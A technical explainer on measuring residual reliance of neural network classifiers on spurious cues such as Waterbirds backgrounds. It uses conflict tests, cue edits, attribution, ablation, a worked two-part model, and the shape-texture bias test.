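# Measuring how much a trained network still relies on a spurious cue: conflict tests, cue edits, attribution and ablation

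## What it means for a network to still rely on a cue

A neural network classifier is a program that learns from examples to label inputs. Training adjusts its weights until its answers match the labels in a training set. This favours any property of the input that predicts the label, whether or not the label is about that property. When an easy property usually accompanies the label, a network often learns it first. Researchers call such a property a spurious cue, or a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for the same problem, including dataset bias and simplicity bias.

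Later in training, the network may also learn the intended property, and its answers improve. It is then hard to say how much the network still depends on the cue, because "depends" can mean several things, and a network can pass a test for one of them while failing a test for another.

The standard case is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a new scene, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gives the counts that *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*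 (2026) lists:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%, and the remaining 240 wrong. The background is the spurious cue because it predicts the label in training, although the task is to classify the bird. The kind of bird is the core feature, the property that defines the correct label. The 240 images are conflict inputs, on which the cue and the core feature indicate different labels.

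Whether a property is spurious depends on the task, so the same property can be the target in one task and a spurious cue in another. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) also reverse the task of classifying birds, making the background the target and the bird the distraction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) stress in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the analyst has to judge whether a given dependence is spurious for the use at hand.

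A classifier produces a raw score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score for the correct label minus the score for the competing one. A positive margin means the answer is right, and a larger one means the scores would have to change more to make it wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues note that on Waterbirds, the scores are close to the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the background alone. This allows a simple model in which the bird contributes b to the margin, a matching background adds c, and a conflicting background is assumed to subtract the same amount. The margin is then b + c when bird and background agree and b − c when they conflict.

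Accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor measure of how much a network relies on the background. When bird and background agree, a margin of 4 can come from b = 4 and c = 0, from b = 3 and c = 1, or from b = 0 and c = 4.

A network computes its scores through a series of layers, and the numbers produced by the layers before the scores are its internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property from that activity. The probe is separate from the network and does not affect the network's scores.

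### Encoded, used, decisive

People conflate three questions when they ask whether a network "still relies" on the background. The first is whether the network's internal activity encodes the background, so that someone reading the activity could tell water from land. The second is whether the background affects the output, so that the scores would change if the same bird appeared against a different background. The third is whether that switch would also change the label.

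A network can encode the background without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues propose repairing a network by freezing every layer except the last, which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and retraining that last layer on images in which bird and background are unrelated. Ideally, the weights on the outputs that encode the background drop to zero, and the scores stop responding to the background. But the earlier layers have not changed, so a probe on them predicts the background exactly as well as before. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) likewise states that last-layer retraining changes how much each feature contributes to the prediction but leaves the cue just as easy to decode.

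*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an even smaller example, which can be checked by hand. A network takes three numbers i, j and k. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second unit. A probe on the third unit recovers k perfectly, yet deleting that unit doesn't change the output. The input k still affects the output, but only through the second unit. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network uses the activity the probe reads, and it can suggest the wrong location for a property the network uses elsewhere.

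The literature on probes largely agrees that a probe can detect a cue in a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats the disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, argue that a probe's success is no evidence for or against use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that activity may just contain leftovers from earlier processing. This matters in practice because networks tend to keep the cue in their activity after they have learned the core feature, as Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) report in *Complexity Matters*.

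A network can also use the background without the background changing its answer. If b = 3 and c = 1, a gull over the sea gets a margin of 4 and the same gull over a forest gets 2. Both answers are right, even though changing the background halves the margin. For a gull half hidden in reeds, b might be only 0.5. Its margin is then 1.5 over water and −0.5 over land, and the second answer is wrong. The network is the same in both examples, so whether a cue is decisive depends on the inputs as well as the network. A tester who picks only clear photographs will miss the cases where the cue is decisive.

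A background that decides an answer must affect the scores, and to do so it must leave some trace in the activity between the pixels and the output. A probe can still miss that trace. Barez and colleagues point out that low probe accuracy may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it. A probe can also appear to detect the background when it detects only the kind of bird. On the Waterbirds training images, such a probe would still name the background correctly 95% of the time. To avoid this error, the tester has to score the probe on images where bird and background are independent, such as the validation and test images of Sagawa and colleagues, who divided each kind of bird equally between land and water.

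Residual reliance, which all these tests are meant to measure, is how much a network's output still depends on the cue after the network has learned the core feature. Decoding a cue such as the background from the network's activations does not show that the network uses it. The network may also still rely on the cue when changing it leaves every predicted label the same, because the output scores can shift without changing the label.

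### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

Someone who announces that a network "has stopped using the background" could mean any of the following.

1. The cue no longer decides the tested answers. On a named set of inputs, changing the cue leaves every predicted label as it was.
2. The output no longer responds to the cue. Over a stated range of inputs, changing the cue moves the output by no more than a stated tolerance. This is full replacement.
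3. No pathway from the cue to the output remains. Nothing inside the network could carry a change in the cue through to the scores, on these inputs or on others. This is mechanism removal.
4. The network no longer encodes the cue. From some named layer onward, nobody could read the cue from the activity.

Veitch and colleagues define a strict form of full replacement. Let Z be the information that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, apart from inputs that have probability zero. A trained network will rarely satisfy this equality exactly, which is the reason for the tolerance. The tolerance has to be small compared with the margins. If it is 0.2, the cue may still flip any answer with a margin below 0.2, and the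 second claim then no longer implies the first.

Veitch and colleagues also note that the condition is hard to check, because ordinary data never contain both X(z) and X(z′). Each photograph, for example, captures only one value of the cue. Waterbirds is an exception, since anyone can paste the same cut-out bird onto both backgrounds. When the cue is the genre of a film review, there is no similarly clean way to change it and leave the rest of the review the same.

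The gull with margins of 4 and 2 shows how the first claim differs from the second. The second differs from the third in a hypothetical network with two routes from the background to the output, one that adds 2 to the margin over water and one that subtracts 2. The routes cancel on every tested image, so the output does not respond to the background. But both routes are intact, and further training that weakened one of them would bring the dependence back. A unit that responds only to backgrounds more extreme than any in the test set would have a similar effect.

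The third and fourth claims differ over dead-end activity, which a probe can read but which doesn't affect the network's output. The fourth claim has to name a layer because the pixels themselves encode the background, so every image classifier starts with that information. If everything the network computes passes through the named layer, and that layer contains no information about the background, then no pathway from the background to the output can survive. This is why the fourth claim comes last. It is also more than most testers need, since dead-end activity doesn't change the network's answers.

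Which claim is worth testing depends on what will be done with the network. The first may be enough for a fixed classifier that will only ever be given photographs like the tested ones. If somebody acts on the scores as a measure of confidence, the second claim becomes relevant, because a background that shifts the scores is already a fault. The third matters if the network will be trained further. All four are claims that something is absent, so they are easier to refute than to establish. A single gull whose label changes with the background refutes the first claim for any set that includes it, while no finite number of gulls can establish the third.

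### Four families of measurement

Conflict tests run the network on inputs where the cue and the core feature indicate different labels. Conflict accuracy is the share of these inputs on which the network gives the core feature's label. It estimates how often the core feature outweighs the cue when the two disagree.

Cue edits estimate the cue's effect on the output by changing only the cue in an input and comparing the outputs before and after. The difference is measured by the flip rate (the share of inputs whose predicted label changes) or by the shift in margin. A related method, suppression, degrades one kind of information, such as texture, without supplying a contrary cue, to estimate how much performance depends on having that information.

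Attribution doesn't change the input. It scores each part, such as a pixel or word, by how much that part contributes to one output. The sum of the scores over the background estimates the background's contribution to that output, as the chosen method defines "contribution".

Ablation replaces the activity of an internal component with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching instead inserts the component's activity from a different input. Both methods estimate how much the output depends on the component. This estimate is informative about the cue only if the tester has separate evidence that the component carries the cue.

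Probes don't belong to these families because they measure only whether a network encodes a cue. They are useful for finding components worth ablating, and Barez and colleagues recommend them mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

### Preference under conflict and reliance on ordinary inputs

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) popularized conflict tests by introducing images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, to test which of the two determines a network's classification. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the result does not establish what the network relies on in general. A cue can dominate a conflict because it is more conspicuous, they argue, and a network may rely heavily on a feature in natural images even if that feature does not dominate in conflicts. Jiang,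 Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two quantities in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*: cue preference is which cue dominates when cues disagree, and feature reliance is how much successful recognition of ordinary images depends on each cue.

The simple model of the margin shows how much the two measures can differ. Let b = 3 and c = 5 for every image. When the background conflicts with the bird, the margin is −2, so conflict accuracy is zero. If the background is replaced with plain grey, which contributes nothing, the margin is 3 and every answer is right, so by this measure the network does not need the background. Both results are correct, because the background outweighs the bird when they conflict, but the network can still classify every image from the bird alone.

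The reverse happens when the conflict set is easier than ordinary photographs. If c = 1 and the conflict set contains only clear birds with b = 3, conflict accuracy is perfect. But if ordinary photographs include birds so obscured that b = −0.5, a matching background raises the margin to 0.5 and makes the answer correct. Those answers become wrong when the background is greyed out.

A preference score also doesn't measure how strongly a network responds to either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical networks. One gives the shape label on 8% of conflict images and the texture label on 2%, while the other gives them on 80% and 20%. The usual score, shape answers divided by the total of shape and texture answers, is 0.8 for both, although the second network responds to each cue ten times as often. The same problem affects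 comparisons between two stages of training. If the score moves towards the core feature, the network may have become more sensitive to that feature, or it may only have lost sensitivity to the cue faster than to everything else.

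## One small network, measured four ways

The measurements are easier to compare on a network small enough to solve by hand, because the true size of the cue's effect is known in advance. Qiu and colleagues use such a network to explain why a cue persists after the core feature has been learned. Its output is

output = a·(core) + b·(cue)

where the core feature and the cue are each +1 or −1. The label always equals the core feature, and the network predicts whichever label matches the sign of the output. The cue agrees with the label in a share λ of the training data. The output is the score for the label +1 minus the score for the label −1, so the margin is a + b when cue and core agree and a − b when they conflict. This is the earlier model of the gull and its background with new letters: a is now the bird's contribution and b the background's. Residual reliance is b.

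### How much of the cue training leaves in place

Training adjusts a and b to reduce a loss. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which with two labels gives an input of margin m the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where log is the natural logarithm. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Averaged over the training data, it is

L = λ·log(1 + e^(−(a+b))) + (1−λ)·log(1 + e^(−(a−b)))

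For a given a, the best b is the one at which the derivative of L with respect to b is zero:

λ/(1 + e^(a+b)) = (1−λ)/(1 + e^(a−b))

The left side is the pull from the agreeing inputs, whose margins grow with b, and the right side is the opposite pull from the conflict inputs. L is convex in b, so the point where they balance is the only minimum.

Take λ = 0.9. At a = 0 the condition reduces to e^b = λ/(1−λ) = 9, so b = log 9 = 2.20. As a grows, the best b falls, but it soon levels off:

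| a | Best b | b/a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | – |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

When a is large, the 1 in each denominator is negligible and e^a cancels from both sides. That leaves λe^(−b) = (1−λ)e^b, so b tends to ½·log(λ/(1−λ)), which is ½·log 9 = 1.10.

As a goes to infinity, the ratio b/a goes to 0, but b itself does not, contrary to a remark by Qiu and colleagues. At a = 15, which they take as a likely practical maximum, the best b is still 1.10. They say the cue persists because real training stops at a finite a. The corrected limit makes their conclusion stronger, because b would stay positive however long training ran.

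This happens because using the cue removes the same share of the loss, however small the loss has become. For large a, the loss is about e^(−a) without the cue and 2√(λ(1−λ))·e^(−a) with the best b. At λ = 0.9, the factor 2√(λ(1−λ)) is 0.6, so using the cue removes 40% of the loss.

This derivation holds a fixed while choosing b, whereas real training changes both at once. A theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) covers that case for linear classifiers that can fit their training data perfectly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small weight changes to reduce the loss, makes the weights grow in proportion to log t after t steps. They grow in the max-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. For almost all datasets, the remainder of the weights stays bounded.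 In the two-part model, the max-margin direction is the core feature alone, because any b would reduce the margin on conflict inputs. So a grows like log t while b belongs to the bounded remainder, and the paper's equation for the remainder's limit again gives b = ½·log(λ/(1−λ)).

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study the same four combinations of core and cue in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They prove that b/a shrinks only as 1/log t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Once b has settled, halving b/a means doubling a, which requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

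They also tested whether the effect occurs in real networks. They made two copies of a set of images, adding a cue that agreed with the label to one copy and a cue that conflicted with it to the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Although duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, networks trained on this unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on equal numbers of each, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

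Under squared error, which penalizes a margin for differing from 1 in either direction, the best b is (2λ−1)(1−a), so b does reach zero once a = 1. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that, in a linear task with more training examples than input dimensions, a classifier that gives every training input the same positive margin puts no weight on the cue. They therefore propose losses that push margins towards a common value. In the two-part model, the result follows because the margins a + b and a − b are equal only if b = 0.

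### The same network under each measurement

At λ = 0.9, training reaches the network with a = 5 and b = 1.11. Its margin is 6.11 on agreeing inputs and 3.89 on conflict inputs.

On a conflict test it is perfect. Every conflict input has a positive margin, so conflict accuracy is 100%.

Reversing the cue changes none of the predicted labels, so the flip rate is 0%, but it shifts the score by 2b, or 2.2. With cross-entropy, the output can be read as the log odds of a label, so reversing a helpful cue cuts the odds on the correct answer from about 449 to 1 to about 49 to 1. The flip rate supports the claim that the cue decides none of these answers, but the score shift refutes full replacement for any tolerance below 2.2.

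Ablation sets the cue part to zero, which makes every margin 5. Accuracy stays at 100%, but the average loss on the training distribution rises from about 0.0040 to 0.0067. On a test set with equal numbers of agreeing and conflict inputs, ablation lowers the average loss from 0.0112 to 0.0067. The cue part reduces the loss on agreeing inputs (0.0022 with it, 0.0067 without) and increases it on conflict inputs (0.0202 with it, 0.0067 without), so the mix of inputs determines whether ablation raises or lowers the average loss. Testers who report that ablating a component "improved the loss" therefore need to specify the inputs they used.

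The attribution result depends on the choice of reference input. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, takes the difference in output between an input and this reference, called the baseline, and divides it among the input's parts. In this network, the cue's share is b times the difference between the cue's value in the input and its value in the baseline. For an input with cue +1, that is b = 1.11 if the baseline cue is 0, 2b = 2.2 if it is −1, and 0 if it is +1. Each result is correct for its baseline, but someone who saw only the last would conclude that the network ignores the cue.

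### When the core evidence is weak or varies

Suppose the core evidence weakens, as with the gull in the reeds, so that a falls to 1 while b stays at 1.11. The margin on conflict inputs is now −0.11, so conflict accuracy drops from 100% to 0% and the flip rate rises from 0% to 100%. Reversing the cue still moves the score by 2.2, as it did before.

The jump is so abrupt only because every input has the same core strength. In a more realistic version, core strength is normally distributed across inputs, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. A negative value means that the network's core evidence favors the wrong class, as it might for a gull shaped unusually like a landbird. Keeping b at 1.11 makes the three cases comparable, although training on these inputs would produce a larger b, because those with weak core evidence contribute much of the loss.

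| Core strength | Error when the cue conflicts | Error with the cue removed | Error when the cue agrees | Flip rate | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2 |
| Always 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.2 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 2 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.2 |

In the last row, the cue causes only 2.0 percentage points of the 2.6% conflict error. On that 2.0% of inputs, the core strength is between 0 and 1.11, so the network would answer correctly without the cue, but the conflicting cue makes it wrong. On the other 0.6%, the core strength is below zero, and the network would answer wrongly even with no cue present. A network with b = 0 would still get 0.6% of conflict inputs wrong, so a tester who treated raw conflict error as a measure of reliance would wrongly conclude that this network relied on the cue.

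The flip rate is higher than 2.0% because it also includes the 0.5% of inputs where an agreeing cue corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong.

Subtracting the error with the cue removed isolates the cue's effect on accuracy, but this effect depends on the mean core strength as well as b. If the mean core strength were 3 instead of 5, the same b would produce a conflict error of 17.2%, compared with 6.7% with the cue removed. The difference would be 10.5 percentage points, five times as large as with a mean of 5, because more inputs would have core evidence weak enough for the cue to overturn.

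### What happened in trained networks

The two-part model assumes that the network has already separated the core feature from the cue. Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces anything like this separation.

The inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. One group of positions determined the core feature, another determined the cue, and the rest were noise. In the parity task, each feature was the product of all the values in its group, which is hard to learn because the product can't be predicted until every value is known. The cue used 4 positions and the core feature 10. In the staircase task, each feature depended on whether the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … was at least zero. A network can learn this sum one term at a time. The main staircase runs used 7 positions for the cue and 14 for the core feature. The standard network had two layers and 100 hidden neurons, and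 it trained on fresh examples throughout, so it could not succeed by memorizing them.

On parity, the network first followed the cue and later learned the core feature. On the staircase, it learned parts of both at once. Stronger correlations slowed the learning of the core feature, especially above a threshold of about 0.8, but even at λ = 0.99 the network eventually fitted it perfectly. The two-part model gives a reason for the delay. Once it fits the cue, inputs where the cue and core feature agree have low loss, so they contribute little to learning the core feature. When a = 0 and b is at its best value for the cue alone, the gradient on a is 4λ(1−λ) times what it would be without the correlation, or 0.36 times at λ = 0.9.

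The hidden neurons also split into two groups. Some developed large weights on the cue positions early and kept them. The neurons that later learned the core feature had not shown this early growth. Qiu and colleagues found a similar split in a four-layer network trained on the staircase.

For photographs the evidence is less direct. The last layer of a Waterbirds network was retrained once to identify the bird and once to identify the background. This gave sizable weights to 135 neurons for the bird and 72 for the background, with only 6 in both sets. That supports the model's assumption of separate parts, at least at the last layer. However, the retrained weights show where each feature can be decoded, not how the original last layer used it.

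Whether the network retained the cue depended on λ. Qiu and colleagues tracked the cue by repeatedly retraining the last layer to predict it on balanced data, which amounts to probing the hidden layer. At high λ, the cue remained easy to decode long after the network had learned the core feature, and the weights of the cue neurons stayed large even with a penalty on large weights. At λ near 0.6, the cue became harder to decode and these weights shrank as the network learned the core feature.

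The two-part model doesn't predict this fading, since its best b at λ = 0.6 only halves, from 0.41 to 0.20. But it does suggest why the cue would be easier to lose. At λ = 0.6 the cue reduces the remaining loss by only about 2%, compared with 40% at λ = 0.9, so training does little to maintain it.

Last-layer retraining, the repair that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, reduced the weights on the cue neurons much more than those on the core neurons. Qiu and colleagues report these average last-layer weights:

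| Task and last layer | Core neurons | Cue neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Parity, retrained on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| Parity, retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase, original | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Staircase, retrained on the original data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Staircase, retrained on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

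As the model predicts, the cue weights are near zero after balanced retraining. Balanced data means λ = 0.5, and the best b is then 0 at every a. Retraining on the original data leaves more weight on the cue, which the model also predicts.

In both cases the hidden cue neurons remain intact, so a later change to the last layer could restore their influence. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show a comparable recovery in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. One output had stopped indicating a feature, but it partly recovered when they restored a single bias (a constant added before the output's activation threshold) without changing the internal representation.

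These histories may not carry over to networks that start from pretrained weights. Qiu and colleagues found that a Waterbirds network starting from random weights never learned to recognize the bird, while pretrained networks relied little on the cue throughout training. Whether a pretrained classifier learns the cue before the core feature therefore needs to be checked.

### Theory of when the cue comes first and when it stays

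In the two-part model, the core feature would be learned faster than the cue if both were equally strong. At the start of training, when a and b are both 0, the pull on a is 0.5 and the pull on b is (2λ−1)/2, which is 0.4 at λ = 0.9. The cue needs some advantage in strength or simplicity to be learned first.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that a simplified network learns the cue faster than the core feature early in training if the cue's strength, discounted for its imperfect correlation with the label, exceeds the core feature's strength. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the cue's early contribution to the output grows in proportion to its correlation with the label and to the square of its magnitude. If the cue is also much less noisy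 than the core feature, then by the end of this early phase it almost alone determines the output on most inputs. Both results describe only early training, so they don't establish whether the network keeps relying on the cue.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the training of a two-layer network from its random start. They train it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The core feature is whether two input values differ (XOR), and the cue is a third value. They use λ for the share of conflict inputs, the reverse of its meaning in this report.

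Their theorem assumes an almost perfect cue, with the share of conflict inputs shrinking faster than 1/log d as the number of input values d grows. Under this and some technical conditions, after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on agreeing inputs and 0% on conflict inputs. The network's reliance on the cue grows exponentially at first and soon gives the agreeing inputs large margins. Those inputs then contribute very little to learning XOR, and the conflict inputs are too rare to make up for them.

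If the share of conflict inputs is constant, the cue instead stops growing when its contribution to the margin reaches log(λ/(1−λ)) in the notation used here, which is again 2.20 at λ = 0.9. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the cue weights rose and then fell, but not to zero. Several neurons learned XOR at around step 500, and the network split into separate core and cue neurons. The fall in the cue weights fits the two-part model, in which the best b drops from 2.20 towards 1.10 as a grows.

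LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they do prove that, for one idealized neuron, the core feature eventually overtakes the cue and grows at the rate 2λ(1−λ)·log(λ/(1−λ)). This formula is a poor guide to speed in general because it gives a rate of zero at λ = 0.5, where the cue carries no information and nothing should delay learning XOR. The rate is zero there because the idealization ties the neuron's output weight to the size of its cue weight. The evidence that the network retains the cue after learning the core feature therefore comes from simulations and experiments, both in their work and in that of Qiu and colleagues. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis is also limited to two-layer networks, inputs of ±1, and one cue competing with one core feature.

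Whether a network's reliance on a cue persists or fades may also depend on the learning rate, which scales the weight changes at each step. Qiu and colleagues assume that the cue neurons stay at their best value while the core feature develops. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) drops this assumption, based on experiments with colored digits. At a high learning rate, one large update sometimes reset a neuron's growing use of the color cue. Mistakes on conflict inputs presumably triggered these updates.

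In other settings the cue can dominate permanently, even when a simple core feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 input dimensions. One dimension held the core feature, which determined the label, and another held a cue ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on its training data, including the conflict examples, but only about 30% on new conflict examples. It had used the cue to fit the agreeing examples and the noise to fit the conflict examples. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help.

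Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough cue and enough noise dimensions, the max-margin classifier itself gives the cue a larger contribution than the core feature. In the two-part model's terms, b/a then settles above 1 instead of shrinking to 0. The two-part model does not show this because it has no noise dimensions that a classifier could use to memorize the exceptions.

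## Building and scoring conflict inputs

A conflict test has to use inputs that the network did not see in training. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier that memorized the conflict examples in its training set and failed on most new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that image networks often reached perfect training accuracy on the groups where the cue doesn't help, but did consistently poorly on new images from those groups. If a tester pastes birds onto backgrounds, both the birds and the backgrounds should be new.

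### Making the inputs

The tester pairs every value of the core feature with every value of the cue, using each pair equally often, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. With k labels and one cue value for each, the cue and core feature agree in k of the k² combinations and conflict in the other k² − k.

Inputs whose cue agrees with the label need a separate score. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained networks on handwritten digits in five classes, each with a usual color, and colored the test digits at random, so about one test digit in five had its usual color. A network that used only color would get about 20% of the test set right but 0% of the conflict inputs.

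The core feature and the cue should each be recognizable alone. If the network can't identify a blurred gull on a plain background, its wrong answer for that gull over a forest isn't evidence that it relied on the forest. The tester can check this by running the network on the bird without the scene and on the scene without the bird. But dropping every input that fails this check leaves only the clear birds, for which the background is least likely to determine the answer. Reporting results both with and without the dropped inputs is safer.

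How strong to make the cue depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate how often a background will mislead a network in use, the tester should make the background as prominent as it is in use. To find out which of two cues a network relies on more, the tester has to make their strengths comparable, but there is no natural unit for comparing a gull with a forest. The tester could match the cues by how often people can name each one or by how often the network can, and the two methods may give different results. Varying the strength, for example by fading the background in steps, avoids the need to choose a single level.

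Each conflict input also needs a control with the same core feature and a neutral cue, one that favors no label. For a bird, this could be a plain grey background or a street. Plain grey is unlike anything in the training set and may lower accuracy for that reason alone, so it helps to try several neutral backgrounds.

In text, it is harder to neutralize a cue without changing anything else, so testers sometimes compare groups of existing texts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screen that selects texts whose label conflicts with the one a cue suggests, and measures how often the classifier gives the suggested label anyway. A statistical test checks whether this rate is higher than on texts without the cue. The two groups may differ in other ways, so a higher rate is only a reason to investigate further. The screen also runs on training data, so a classifier that has memorized the labels of the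 conflicting texts would pass.

The tester should let the network choose among all its labels and count three kinds of answer: the core feature's label, the cue's label, and anything else. Small groups of conflict inputs give imprecise scores. Waterbirds, for example, has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 80% on a test group of that size would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

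### Three scores and what they hide

Conflict accuracy is the simplest score:

conflict accuracy = (conflict inputs given the core feature's label) / (all conflict inputs)

Accuracy pooled over all conflict inputs can hide large differences between kinds of conflict. Suppose a network is right on 95% of landbirds on water and 50% of waterbirds on land. If the test set has the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, with 184 landbirds on water for every 56 waterbirds on land, the pooled accuracy is 84.5%.

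Worst-group accuracy reveals that failure. A group is one combination of label and cue value, so Waterbirds has four:

worst-group accuracy = the lowest value, over all groups, of (inputs in the group labeled correctly) / (inputs in the group)

In the example, worst-group accuracy is at most 50%. That number alone doesn't show which group is worst or why the network does badly on it, and the group need not be a conflict group. Worst-group accuracy is also noisier than average accuracy, because it depends on one group, often a small one, and taking the minimum favors groups that scored low by chance. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists an average accuracy of 84.1 ± 1.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 69.1 ± 4.7% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, compared with 92.1% and 91.2% for the paper's own training method.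 The small gap under that method means that the network is about equally accurate on every group, but the background can still shift its scores.

The shape-bias ratio compares two kinds of answer on images that have the shape of one object and the texture of another:

shape-bias ratio = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

The score is N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture), where N_shape is the number of images on which the network gives the shape's label and N_texture the number on which it gives the texture's label. Answers that match neither label are excluded. A network that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and so does one that recognizes both cues perfectly and follows each half the time. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the per-category scores, which can stay high even if the network always follows texture in a few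 categories.

### The shape–texture test

The ratio comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues studied four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. They may have needed texture, or they may have failed because these images look so different from photographs.

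Geirhos and colleagues therefore made conflict images by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. The textures came from 48 images, three per category. The elephant textures were patches of skin, and the bottle textures were images of many bottles together. They replaced any source image that at least one of the four networks misclassified.

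The test set had five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so 1,200 remained for scoring. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 category icons.

| | Shape answers, as a share of shape and texture answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
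| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People told to ignore the shapes and pick the texture still leaned towards shape. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Training a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each image had the texture of a random painting raised its share of shape decisions from 22% to 81%.

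Texture is only loosely a spurious cue, because fur is real evidence that an animal is a cat. The experimenters told participants that no answer was right or wrong. Treating shape as the core feature is a convention of the test, and a low ratio is a problem only if the classifier is meant to rely on shape.

### What the images got wrong

Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. Kim and colleagues examined this and found three faults in how the images present their cues.

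Conflict images do not separate shape from texture cleanly. If style transfer preserved shape faithfully, the categories that networks recognize best by shape in the conflict images should also be those they recognize best as silhouettes and as edge drawings. The ranking of categories matched the one for edges but not the one for silhouettes, so the images seem to preserve local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contain some shape information. These correlations are indirect evidence, since some categories may be easy in every form. The bottle texture is a clearer example because it is a picture of bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognized their outlines. Burgert and colleagues make the same objection and add that the textures also contain color.

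Style transfer also mixes the cues unevenly, because it gives no control over how much of each survives. Kim and colleagues show an image of a keyboard repainted with elephant skin in which the keyboard is no longer visible. Requiring the networks to recognize the source images does not prevent this, because the cue is lost later, during style transfer.

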